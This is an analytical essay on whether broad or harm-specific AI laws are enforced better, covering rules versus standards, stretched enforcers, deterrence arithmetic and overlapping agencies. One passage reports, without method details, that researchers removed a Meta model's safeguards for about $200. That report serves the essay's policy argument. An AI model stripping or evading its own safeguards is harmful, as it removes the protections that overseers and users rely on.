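# Broad and Harm-Specific AI Laws: How the Scope of a Statute Affects Its Enforcement

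## What makes an AI law broad or narrow, and how enforcement is measured

A legislature worried about biased hiring software, AI-made nude pictures of real people and the most capable AI models can pass one law or three. A single law would use the same definitions for all three problems, sort AI systems by how dangerous they are, and put one set of authorities in charge. Separate laws would each cover one problem and could have their own duties, penalties and enforcers. The European Union put most of its AI rules into one statute, the EU AI Act of 2024. American states have mostly legislated problem by problem. Their lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for legislators.

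"Lumping" means placing several harms under one statute or legal category, and "splitting" means writing a separate statute for each harm, use or kind of system. Lumping produces a broad statute, which lawyers also call omnibus or horizontal. Splitting produces harm-specific statutes, also called targeted or narrow. The terms come from nineteenth-century botany, where lumpers recognised few species and splitters recognised many. *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*, an essay from the National Center for Science Education, traces the pairing to the naturalist Edward Newman in 1845.

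Supporters of broad and narrow AI laws disagree about why AI causes harm. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023), the broad, or horizontal, approach assumes that AI systems are similar enough to cause harm for the same reasons. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act listed five: opacity, complexity, autonomous behaviour, unpredictable change over time and dependence on data. The rival view, which Park calls context-specific, is that most AI harms repeat older problems in the fields where AI is used, so hiring law or medical law is a better place to start. Park prefers this view and doubts that a system whose only danger is physical should also have to satisfy rules on fairness and privacy.

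*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules in five jurisdictions, found that all five mix broad and narrow laws. China, for instance, has separate rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI, but its internet regulator issues them under broader statutes.

### The harms

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms that come from using AI into six categories. They leave out environmental damage and copyright, which arise from building the systems.

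| Category | Example of the harm | Example of an American law |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | Fabricated campaign images; sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act (federal) |
| Bias in automated decisions | Discriminatory hiring or credit software | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since replaced |
| Privacy and surveillance | Face databases built from scraped photographs | Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act |
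| Economic harm | Lost jobs; imitation of singers' voices | Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
| Security threats | Mass phishing; help with weapons | California's SB 53 |
| Psychological harm | Chatbots that encourage self-harm in teenagers | California's SB 243 |

The categories overlap, as Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge. A shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade privacy, raise prices and discriminate at once. The categories also combine different kinds of harm. One includes both doctored campaign pictures and nudification, the use of AI to turn a picture of a real person into a nude or sexual image without consent. A doctored campaign picture does harm by fooling voters, while a fake nude harms the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake.

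The proof required also differs from row to row. A fake nude can be seen directly once someone finds it. Bias is a statistical property of many decisions, and researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. When a chatbot is suspected of harming a teenager, the company often holds the only records of how long the teenager used it. This variety rules out a single duty, with a single kind of proof, for everything in the table. Curl and Rozenshtein go further and conclude that legislators will probably need many AI bills rather than one omnibus bill. That doesn't quite follow from variety alone, since one statute can have six chapters with a different duty in each.

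### Technologies, parties and duties

A statute can be broad in the number of harms it addresses, in the technologies and parties it covers, and in how vaguely it states those parties' duties. It can be broad in one of these ways without being broad in the others.

Some laws cover a technology, such as generative models, in all its uses, while others cover a use, such as hiring, whatever technology is involved. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating by use and relying on technical proxies only sparingly. Laws also differ in which parties they regulate. Curl and Rozenshtein count seven stages at which a law can intervene: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, platforms and end users. The two parties that matter most here are the provider, which develops or supplies an AI system (called a "developer"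 in some American laws), and the deployer, which uses it on other people. An employer that buys a program to rank applicants is a deployer.

A law's vagueness depends on whether it sets rules or standards. A rule fixes, before people act, what the law forbids or requires. For example, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. A standard leaves what the law forbids or requires for a regulator or court to decide afterwards, as when Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. The usual analysis of rules and standards, from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), is based on this difference in timing.

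Rules can be over-inclusive, covering harmless conduct, and under-inclusive, missing harmful conduct. California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. Anyone who knows how many operations a model's training used can apply the threshold, but it covers a large model that is harmless and misses a smaller one that is dangerous. A standard could in principle separate the two, though people would have to argue in each case about whether the model is dangerous.

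Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates whether people can tell in advance what a law requires from how finely the law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. A rule may be crude, like one computing threshold for all models, or detailed, with forty pages of exceptions. A law's length and detail are therefore poor guides to whether a firm can tell in advance what it must do.

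Laws that newspapers describe alike can be quite different in these three ways. Colorado's 2024 act addressed one harm, discrimination, but it covered many sectors and imposed a vague duty. SB 53 covers several kinds of catastrophe but very few companies. The Take It Down Act addresses a narrow harm and sets an exact removal deadline, but the deadline applies to a great many platforms. American consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, is broad in all three ways and predates modern AI.

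### Risk categories, timing and enforcers

Drafters of broad statutes usually divide AI systems into risk categories, because it would make little sense to impose the same duties on a spam filter and a parole algorithm. Each category groups systems that the drafters judge to be similarly dangerous, and the law treats those systems alike. The EU AI Act bans some systems, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires some transparency for others, and leaves the rest largely alone.

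*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) takes five tasks for a risk-based scheme from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: deciding who or what is at risk, deciding how much risk is tolerable, assessing the risks, sorting them into categories, and tying each category to institutions and resources. Enforcement depends on the last task, because a "high-risk" label changes little without inspectors to enforce it. Fry also objects that nobody can calculate the probability or size of the damage from some AI systems, so sorting them into categories is as much a judgement about whose interests matter as a measurement. A deepfake statute avoids much of this difficulty because its drafters begin from an injury that people have already suffered and can describe.

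Laws differ, too, in when they take hold. Some impose duties before any harm occurs, such as testing, documentation or a licence. Others attach liability afterwards, through damages, fines or prison. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention worth more where harm is fast or irreversible, as with a deepfake in the last days of an election, but note that it obliges legislators to predict harms and tempts them to write too broadly. Liability lets the law learn from actual cases. Victims carry the cost in the meantime, and those without money for a lawyer may never recover it. (This is separate from Kaplow's timing. Colorado's "reasonable care" was a preventive duty in the form of a standard, while the 48-hour deadline is a rule that begins to run only after an image is online.)

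A breach can reach punishment by four enforcement channels:

- A regulator can investigate and fine, as data-protection authorities do in Europe.
- A state attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which is the arrangement in SB 53.
- Injured people can sue under the statute themselves if it gives them a private right of action. Illinois's biometric law does, and claims under it and other states' privacy laws led to a settlement worth about $50 million with the face-recognition company Clearview AI.
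- A prosecutor can bring criminal charges.

A single statute may use several enforcement channels. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors pursue people who publish nonconsensual intimate images, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, pursues platforms that fail to remove them. The choice of channel does not depend on breadth, since a legislature can add a private right of action to a broad statute or a narrow one. This makes the effect of breadth on enforcement hard to isolate.

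### Accountability and its measures

The usual academic definition of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an agency. The actor must explain its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Bovens also holds that sanctions must be possible but need not be imposed. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition to AI.

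Under this definition, a statute can be enforced when three conditions hold: someone owes a duty, someone can detect a breach, and someone can impose a consequence. Many AI policies meet only one or two. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost every body responsible for evaluating AI models lacked the power to act on what it found.

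Researchers have no agreed way to measure enforcement. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found no shared metrics; work on governance measured neither human oversight nor redress for victims. Comparisons of national policy tend to examine only the text. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores what governments' policies provide on paper and states that the score does not estimate enforcement success. Judging enforcement therefore requires simpler facts, and five are available for most laws.

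The first measure of enforcement is whether the law is in force, and parts of one statute can take effect on different dates. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its prohibitions applied only from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", later changed the dates for several high-risk duties. The second measure is investigations opened or lawsuits filed. The third is findings, meaning formal decisions that someone broke the law, though many cases settle without one. The fourth is penalties, both imposed and collected. The fifth is changed conduct, such as a company withdrawing a feature, deleting a database or stopping sales in a state. Changed conduct is the closest of the five to what legislators want, but it is the hardest to attribute to a particular law because companies also respond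 to bad publicity and to customers.

Regulators can impose far more in fines than they collect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies under the EU's general data-protection law, levied €4.04 billion in fines over six years and collected €20 million, about half of one percent, as The Irish Times reported in *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Of more than €530 million in fines from 2025, it had received €125,000. The cause is mostly procedural, since the Commission says that no fine is payable until a court confirms it and that an appeal suspends collection. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the regulator is timid, but a company may pay nothing except legal fees for years after it is fined.

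Whether enforcement appears to rise or fall depends on the measure. The commission's new cases rose 45 percent in 2025, to 16,160, and its concluded cases rose 12 percent, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. But its fines fell by nearly a fifth, from €652 million to €531 million.

Agencies also have a reason to choose measures that make them look good, because several statutes let Congress cut the budgets of agencies that miss their performance targets. *Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) examines fifteen years of enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial-markets regulator. Its abstract, carried by the legal news site JD Supra, reports that the SEC counted many cases two or three times and overstated its fines, and that core enforcement had been flat since 2002 while the agency moved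 towards violations that are easier to prove. The Intercept (2015), reporting on the research, put the SEC's penalties for 2014 at $4.17 billion and its collections at $2.1 billion.

Even accurate counts of enforcement cases can mislead. An old law has had more time to accumulate cases than a new one, and may have had just as few in its early years. A law on frontier models binds a handful of companies, whereas a law on hiring software may bind thousands of employers, so three cases under the first could represent more intense enforcement than thirty under the second. An agency with five investigators will open fewer cases than one with fifty, whatever its statute covers. The size of penalties and the right to sue also affect the number of cases. If people can sue for a fixed sum per violation, private lawyers will look for violations that public agencies don't have the staff to pursue.

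An enforcement count of zero is the most ambiguous. It may mean that companies obey the law, that nobody is looking for breaches, or that breaches can't be seen from outside. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research finding that the certainty of punishment deters crime far more than its severity, and infer that spending money on detection may do more than raising maximum fines. By that reasoning, a law that has produced no penalties could still be working if it has a well-staffed inspectorate. A law probably isn't working if there is no way to find breaches, even if its maximum fine is in the millions.

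## Why a broad statute might be enforced less

Supporters of splitting expect a law that covers many harms to be enforced less against each of them, an effect known as dilution. This may happen because a broad law imposes vaguer duties, gives its enforcers too many firms to watch, unites its opponents, or offers injured people no way to sue. Each reason depends on something besides breadth, such as the wording of a duty or the size of a budget, which legislators can often change without splitting the law.

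### Vague duties

Drafters of a single duty that must cover hiring software, medical devices and chatbots will tend to use words like "appropriate" and "reasonable", which make the duty a standard rather than a rule. Park counted 284 uses of "relevant", 230 of "appropriate" and 41 of "significant" in the May 2024 text of the EU AI Act. These counts are crude because every long statute contains such words, but companies must work out what the words mean while facing fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide revenue for the worst breaches.

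In Kaplow's economic analysis of rules and standards, a rule costs more to write because the legislature or agency has to settle the answer in advance. A standard is vaguer, so it costs more to use. Each firm has to work out what the standard requires, and a court or agency has to do the same work again for every case it judges.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 100 units to write and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. For *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 20 + 5*n*, so the totals are equal at 20 cases. The standard costs less than the rule for 10 cases, at 70 units against 110, but more for 1,000 cases, at 5,020 against 1,100.

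For an enforcer, the cost per case matters most. An agency with 500 units to spend each year could handle 500 cases under the rule and 100 under the standard, if it bore the whole cost of applying them. It might also face fewer violations under the rule. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to obey a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, and a rule makes this cheaper.

The same arithmetic can also favour a broad law, because a legislature that addresses each harm separately has to pay for writing every rule. If six harms each produce *n* cases, six separate rules cost 600 + 6*n* in total, and one standard covering all six costs 20 + 30*n*. The separate rules are cheaper only if each harm produces more than about 24 cases. Fake nudes and automated hiring decisions probably pass that threshold easily, but a law on frontier models may not, because it binds only a handful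 of companies. Standards also become cheaper to apply over time, since later firms and courts learn something from each decision about what the words mean.

Precision has several components, and a law can have one without the others. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, an article from 1983, names three. A rule is transparent if everyone understands its words in the same way, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. Diver compares three ways of deciding when airline pilots must retire:

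- A ban on flying after a sixtieth birthday is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some pilots who are still safe.
- A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to match the purpose, but people will disagree about whom it covers.
- Tables of blood pressure, eyesight, flying hours and other measurements might sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

To choose among them, Diver weighs four kinds of cost, loosely adapted from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974): noncompliance, over- and under-inclusion, writing the rule and applying it. The best balance varies so much from case to case that Diver distrusts generalisations about how precise rules should be.

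Two of Diver's observations support narrow, exact rules for AI. Agencies with many cases tend to adopt the clearest rules. Of four agencies whose penalty policies Diver studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the most transparent policy. Diver would also expect clear rules for offences that are easy to hide, such as carrying dangerous chemicals unsafely. Many breaches of AI law are easy to hide because the evidence is on the company's own servers.

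Diver's account also suggests why a broad law might be vague even if its drafters want exact duties. Legislatures tend to prefer open wording because it is harder to agree on a precise line as more people take part and their values diverge. A bill on six harms brings more interests into the negotiation than a bill on one.

A broad statute can still be precise. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train, a threshold as exact as any in a narrow statute. The number was reportedly a compromise between factions that wanted 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). Separate rules for different kinds of AI can also be vague. Park, who wants such rules, complains that governments on both sides of the debate have drifted towards abstract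 principles.

### Duties that fit badly

Critics also object that broad AI laws group together systems that need different treatment, an error sometimes called overaggregation. A duty can then be a poor fit for some of the systems it covers, however precisely it is worded.

Park's version of the objection is mainly about cost. The European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost 30.5 percent of what firms invest in high-risk AI, plus up to €330,000 per firm to set up a quality-management system. Park argues that the Commission never showed benefits to match these costs, and that separate rules could give the same protection for less. Under Park's alternative, a law would set different goals for different tasks. Self-driving cars and other autonomous systems would have to be safe, systems that allocate jobs or credit would have to be fair and explainable, and rules for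 generative AI would focus on misuse and on infringement of other people's rights.

Some of Park's examples of over-inclusion are weak. Drawing on a 2023 British government paper, Park cites software that spots superficial scratches on machinery in critical infrastructure, and a clothing retailer's customer-service chatbot. But the final Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, even when their use is on the high-risk list, and ordinary chatbots have only transparency duties. Park's argument is also more about what regulation costs firms than how often regulators enforce it. It is relevant to enforcement if inspectors have less time for the one feature that makes a given system dangerous because they must check fairness, robustness, documentation and human oversight in every high-risk system.

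Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, connect poor fit more directly to enforcement. They contrast systems that perform one task, such as predicting whether a tenant will pay the rent, with general-purpose models. One such model might write children's stories, draft contracts and rank job applicants, and each use has different dangers. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it. Rules for the models themselves therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

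Testing is also harder for general-purpose models, and an agency that can't test for a breach will struggle to prove one. A tenant-screening program has a known task, so an inspector can compare its predictions with what tenants did, and a second inspector with the same data should get the same answer. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers use benchmarks, which are often very different from the work people give the model.

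Careless definitions make this worse. Wang and colleagues point to a New Mexico bill, HB 60, which defines AI to include systems that generate content but would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" that produced an output. A lender could name the factors behind a credit score, such as income and past defaults, but nobody can give a comparable list for a paragraph written by a general-purpose model.

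Wang and colleagues think a legislature should regulate general-purpose models separately from decision-making software, but could still keep one fairly broad law for the software instead of writing a statute for each harm. They think hiring, credit and tenant-screening systems raise similar enough concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability to share a set of rules, and they give Colorado's 2024 act as an example.

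### Stretched enforcers

Even a well-drafted broad law may give its enforcer more work than it can do. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model an employer whose worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others.

In a simple version with two tasks, the employer pays *a* for each unit of measured output on the first and *b* on the second. An hour of effort is equally tiring and yields one unit on either task, so the worker puts every extra hour into the task that pays more. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, *b* is zero, and any positive *a* draws effort away from it. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking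 and writing. They also show that the employer can gain by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this reasoning to American federal agencies. Congress doesn't pay agencies for each unit of output, but it can cut their budgets and call their heads to unpleasant hearings. Biber predicts that agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and that compete with easily measured ones. He expects this even if officials are hardworking, free of industry control and want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress can't be sure of their aims and so judges them by results it can measure. His main example is the US Forest Service, which for decades emphasised timber production and was slow to gather information about how well it protected wildlife.

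An authority that enforced both a 48-hour deadline for removing fake nudes and a ban on biased hiring software would be in a similar position. It could record hundreds of late removals, while a single bias case might take a year of statistical work and end in a dispute over which definition of fairness to use. Velikonja found that the SEC moved towards violations that were easier to prove, which fits this pattern, although the SEC deals only with finance.

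One remedy is to give conflicting goals to different agencies. Congress did this in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because critics said an agency responsible for developing nuclear power was a poor judge of its safety. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety work. But Biber thinks this remedy has limited use because many goals are too closely connected to separate. If different agencies managed logging, mining and grazing on the same land, another agency would have to coordinate them, and it would face all the same conflicts. AI products present a similar difficulty. A single chatbot might leak personal data, make sexual images and encourage self-harm, and changing the model to fix one fault could worsen another.

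Biber also discusses leaving the goals with one agency and having a second agency check its decisions. The second agency might only comment, or it might have the power to block a decision, as when the Fish and Wildlife Service reviews other agencies' projects for harm to endangered species. The power to block works better than comments but leads to more lawsuits and delay.

Biber's argument is about agencies, so it applies to statutes only if each statute has its own enforcer, which is often not the case. The Take It Down Act is narrow, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces its platform duties, also polices most of the economy. A broad statute can assign its chapters to different specialist regulators.

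### How many firms an enforcer can deter

A stretched enforcer may also fail to deter the firms it supervises. A firm that cares only about money will obey a law if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by the fine, exceeds what it would gain by breaking the law. Diver lists the same factors and adds the firm's other losses from a violation, which would include those from bad publicity.

Suppose a firm would gain $0.5 million by breaking a law and the fine is $10 million. The firm will obey if its chance of being fined is above 5 percent. Suppose also that the enforcer can investigate 40 firms a year, picks them at random, and fines every offender it investigates.

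| Firms covered | Investigations a year | Chance of a penalty | Fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% | $25 million | $0.5 million |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million |

With 400 firms, the expected penalty is twice the gain from breaking the law, so the law deters violations. If the law covers 2,000 firms and the staff stays the same, the expected penalty falls below the gain. To restore deterrence, the legislature has to raise the fine above $25 million or pay for more than 100 investigations.

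Raising the fine may cost little, but it has limits. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, and the certainty of punishment seems to deter more than its severity. Appeals can also delay payment for years, as the Irish data-protection figures show. Real enforcers have a better option, which is to target the riskiest firms instead of choosing at random. If they can identify the 200 riskiest of the 2,000 firms and spend all 40 investigations on those, each of the 200 has a 20 percent chance of a penalty. The other 1,800 then face no chance of one, which is acceptable only if the enforcer has identified the right 200.

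The example also shows that breadth itself causes little of the dilution. If five narrow laws covering 400 firms each replaced the broad law, and their enforcers split the 40 investigations equally, each enforcer could investigate 8 of its 400 firms, and the chance of a penalty would still be 2 percent. The broad law failed to deter because the legislature gave its enforcer five times as many firms and no more staff. This dilution therefore depends on budgets that don't grow with a law's scope. That may be common, since a legislature can add a chapter to a bill without spending money, but legislatures also pass narrow laws without funding them.

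### China's separate rules

China has separate rules for different uses of AI but one main regulator. Chun and colleagues describe a series of measures, including those on recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Rules in force since January 2023 cover "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and similar content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, leads on these measures, often together with ministries responsible for industry, policing and markets.

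This arrangement could bring the advantages of specific duties. Chun and colleagues say that sector-specific rules make enforcement clearer and more effective, because experts in each field turn general goals into detailed requirements. But the arrangement does little to help an overstretched agency, since each new set of rules adds to its work. China is therefore a poor test of whether splitting a broad statute into narrower ones improves enforcement overall.

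China may also move towards a broader law. Chun and colleagues reported in 2024 that the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had announced plans for a more comprehensive national AI law, though the outcome was uncertain.

### United opponents

A broad law may also give industries a reason to lobby against it together. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $2 million and three industries would each lose $1 million from regulation. If each industry faced a separate law, none would spend $2 million to save $1 million. One law covering all three would put $3 million at stake, so a joint campaign would be worth its cost. Even if the statute stayed in place, the campaign could reduce enforcement by winning a later start date, a new exemption or a smaller inspectorate.

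Broad AI laws have attracted opponents with different complaints. Chun and colleagues report that during the drafting of the EU AI Act, President Emmanuel Macron of France lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. Large technology companies and LAION, a German open-source charity, also lobbied. The 2026 amending regulation has since changed the dates of several high-risk duties in the EU, and Colorado has replaced its 2024 act. These events fit the theory but don't establish it, because legislators may also revise a law when its duties prove hard to carry out.

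The theory requires the three industries to organise and share the cost, which is difficult because each would prefer the others to pay. The problem grows with the number of firms. A small group of rich companies can organise more easily, which makes some narrow laws especially vulnerable. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have applied to only a few developers. It went through ten major revisions in the legislature, and the governor then vetoed it. A broad bill may also unite supporters, such as parents, unions and civil-rights groups, who would have little reason to work together on separate bills.

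### Managing risk instead of compensating victims

The last reason concerns people AI has already injured. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, observes that early writing on AI and law focused on who should pay when a machine replaces a driver or a doctor and something goes wrong. Legislators instead adopted risk regulation, which is meant to reduce the total harm from a technology while letting people use it. An expert agency usually oversees it. Firms typically have to check their data, assess a system's likely effects, reduce the dangers they find, and make some disclosures.

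Risk regulation generally does not give an injured person compensation or a way to complain. Someone who loses a job because of biased software might receive nothing and learn that the employer had completed every assessment the law required. Without a private right of action, enforcement also depends entirely on how many cases the agency can take.

Kaminski's second objection is that risk regulation tends to take the use of a technology for granted. Legislators who adopt it assume they can correct an AI system, and may never ask whether anyone should use it at all. The approach also handles some injuries badly. An agency can estimate how many people a faulty medical device will hurt, but it has no obvious way to measure a loss of dignity or autonomy and weigh it against cost savings. The EU AI Act partly answers this objection by banning some practices outright, including social scoring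 and building face databases through untargeted scraping of images.

Kaminski also gives reasons why legislators chose risk regulation. Many AI harms, like pollution, spread across a large population, and no single victim may have lost enough to justify a lawsuit. A victim who does sue may be unable to prove that the software caused the loss. Some of the harm is only a risk of future injury, for which courts often give no remedy. A private right of action would help little in such cases, but an agency could act before anyone was hurt.

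Breadth and missing remedies are less closely linked than the argument for splitting broad statutes requires. The EU's general data-protection law is very broad, yet it gives individuals a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing. Some narrow laws rely on the same light risk regulation that Kaminski criticises. For example, New York City's law on hiring software requires audits, and a Colorado law on face recognition requires government bodies to publish accountability reports. Kaminski wants legislators to add bans and liability to risk regulation, which they can do in either a broad or a narrow statute.

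## Why a broad statute might be enforced more

Enforcement also fails when no statute covers a harm, or when several agencies share responsibility for it and each leaves it to the others. Supporters of broad statutes think both problems are more common under narrow laws.

### Harms that no statute covers

Suppose that one new AI harm appears at the start of each year, and that a legislature needs three years to pass a statute against each harm and bring it into force. From the third year on, three harms are always without a law, one from the current year and one from each of the previous two. Although the legislature passes a statute every year, it never catches up. If harms appear twice as often, six are always without a law.

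A broad statute that reached new harms automatically would end this backlog, but it would probably take longer to pass. If a "harm-year" is one year in which one harm goes without a law, the separate statutes leave 27 harm-years uncovered over ten years. A broad statute that took six years would leave 21 before it came into force, and one that took seven would leave 28. The broad law is therefore better over a decade only if legislators can finish it within about six years and it reaches harms that its drafters didn't foresee.

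In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) expect separate laws for each risk to be slow and expensive and to leave obvious gaps. They would have regulators approve new AI systems before release, so that an official could stop a dangerous design even if no statute named the danger. Requiring approval isn't quite the same as passing a broad statute, because a legislature could require it only for frontier models. But Arbel and colleagues want the approval process to deal with many harms at once, including those that nobody has yet recognised.

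The delay may be shorter than the example's three years for some harms and longer for others. The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (2026) reports that American state legislators introduced 1,500 AI-related bills in the first part of 2026. With that many proposals, legislators probably pass a statute quickly when a harm alarms voters, as nudification does. They may take much longer to address a harm that few people notice, such as a biased tenant-screening program.

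Broad laws have gaps too. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that the EU AI Act's risk categories miss what chatbots may do to public debate. A chatbot that tailors its answers could leave each user in a private echo chamber, which is hard to measure as a risk. Abiri thinks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a better fit. This proposal also lumps generative AI with other technologies that shape what people read and believe, namely search engines and social media.

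### Redesigning a product to escape a law

A firm may also change its product so that a narrow definition no longer covers it. If complying with a law would cost $2 million and redesigning the product would cost $0.5 million, the firm saves $1.5 million by redesigning, even if the new version does the same harm. A broad law would still cover the new version, so the firm would have less reason to redesign. New York City's law on hiring software has a narrow definition. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can argue that its tool isn't covered because its managers still make the decisions.

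A broad statute may allow the same escape, because risk categories also have boundaries. The EU AI Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch worries about officials who simply adopt what such a system produces, since people check output less carefully once the task becomes routine. Herbosch also points out that simpler software, which may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, can discriminate in much the same way as software that meets it.

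How precisely a law defines its subject may affect enforcement more than how many harms it covers. A firm can design around a threshold or a list of features, but it can't easily design around a duty to take reasonable care, because it doesn't know what a court will consider reasonable. However, standards like this create more work in each case.

### One regulator and many cases

Different harms may have a single cause. For example, a hiring program, a tutoring app and a medical chatbot might all use the same general-purpose model, and a fault in the model might lead to four complaints about each product. If three agencies each handled one product and investigated only after ten complaints, none would act. A single agency with the same threshold would receive all twelve complaints and investigate. It might then find the fault and have the developer correct all three products at once.

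Schwab and colleagues give a technical reason to expect such cases. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, but a regulator may not be able to detect them by examining any one product. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, for instance, depends on its training data and safety tuning. Yet in the twenty jurisdictions they examined, prohibitions addressed what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do. To enforce a prohibition on use, a regulator must usually wait for someone to misuse the model.

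Arbel and colleagues add that regulators often can't supervise every later use of a model. People downloaded the language model BERT 38 million times in February 2024 alone. Arbel and colleagues also describe how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. The difficulty of supervising later uses is a reason to examine models before release. The experiment also shows a limit of regulating only the developer, since the researchers were able to undo Meta's precautions.

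So far, few governments have given a regulator this wider view. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they mapped imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Supporters of broad statutes could cite the EU as an example, but its duty sits in a separate chapter for general-purpose models and could have been a separate statute.

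A broad statute doesn't guarantee that anyone will connect related cases. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of incident reporting under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 (Gomez and others, 2026), which found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. Agencies enforcing separate laws could get some of the benefit of a single regulator by sharing complaints, if the law lets them exchange confidential information. A single regulator may also neglect the harms that are hardest to measure, as the multitask model predicts.

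### When agencies share a subject

When separate agencies enforce separate statutes, a harm may be the responsibility of no agency or of several. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen called these outcomes "underlapping" and "overlapping" jurisdiction in a 2006 article. Underlap is bad for enforcement, but overlap can help or hurt it.

Suppose one agency detects 30 percent of violations. If a second agency independently detects 30 percent too, together they detect 51 percent, because 49 percent (70 percent of 70 percent) escape both. Now suppose each agency relies on the other and cuts its effort until it detects only 10 percent. Together they detect 19 percent, less than the 30 percent that one agency would detect alone. Two agencies do better than one only if each still detects more than about 16 percent.

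Agencies are likely to neglect enforcement when it is expensive and the public can't tell which of them failed to act. A second enforcer is a more useful backup when it has its own budget and sources of information, and when the first may be short of staff or too close to the industry. If both rely on the same reports from the company, the second adds little because they will tend to miss the same violations.

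Legislators can reduce the risk of neglect by deciding in advance which agency acts first and which can step in if it doesn't. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2014) examines shared jurisdiction under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. The act gives the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the lead in enforcing federal consumer-finance law against large banks. Another banking regulator can recommend a case to the Bureau, and may bring the case itself if the Bureau hasn't acted within 120 days.

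Merging the agencies is a less promising remedy. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue that consolidation won't solve the problems of divided authority, because lawmakers divide it so often and their reasons for doing so persist. They recommend formal agreements between agencies, duties to consult, and joint policymaking. In a reply, Biber (2012) argues that governments will always have to find a balance between two extremes, one of which is lumping decisions on different issues together.

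Lawmakers often divide authority within a single law, too. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of cooperation between agencies, cites research by Farhang and Yaver (2016) in which the average American law gave powers to almost three executive agencies. A broad AI law that relies on existing regulators would have the same coordination problems as a set of narrow ones.

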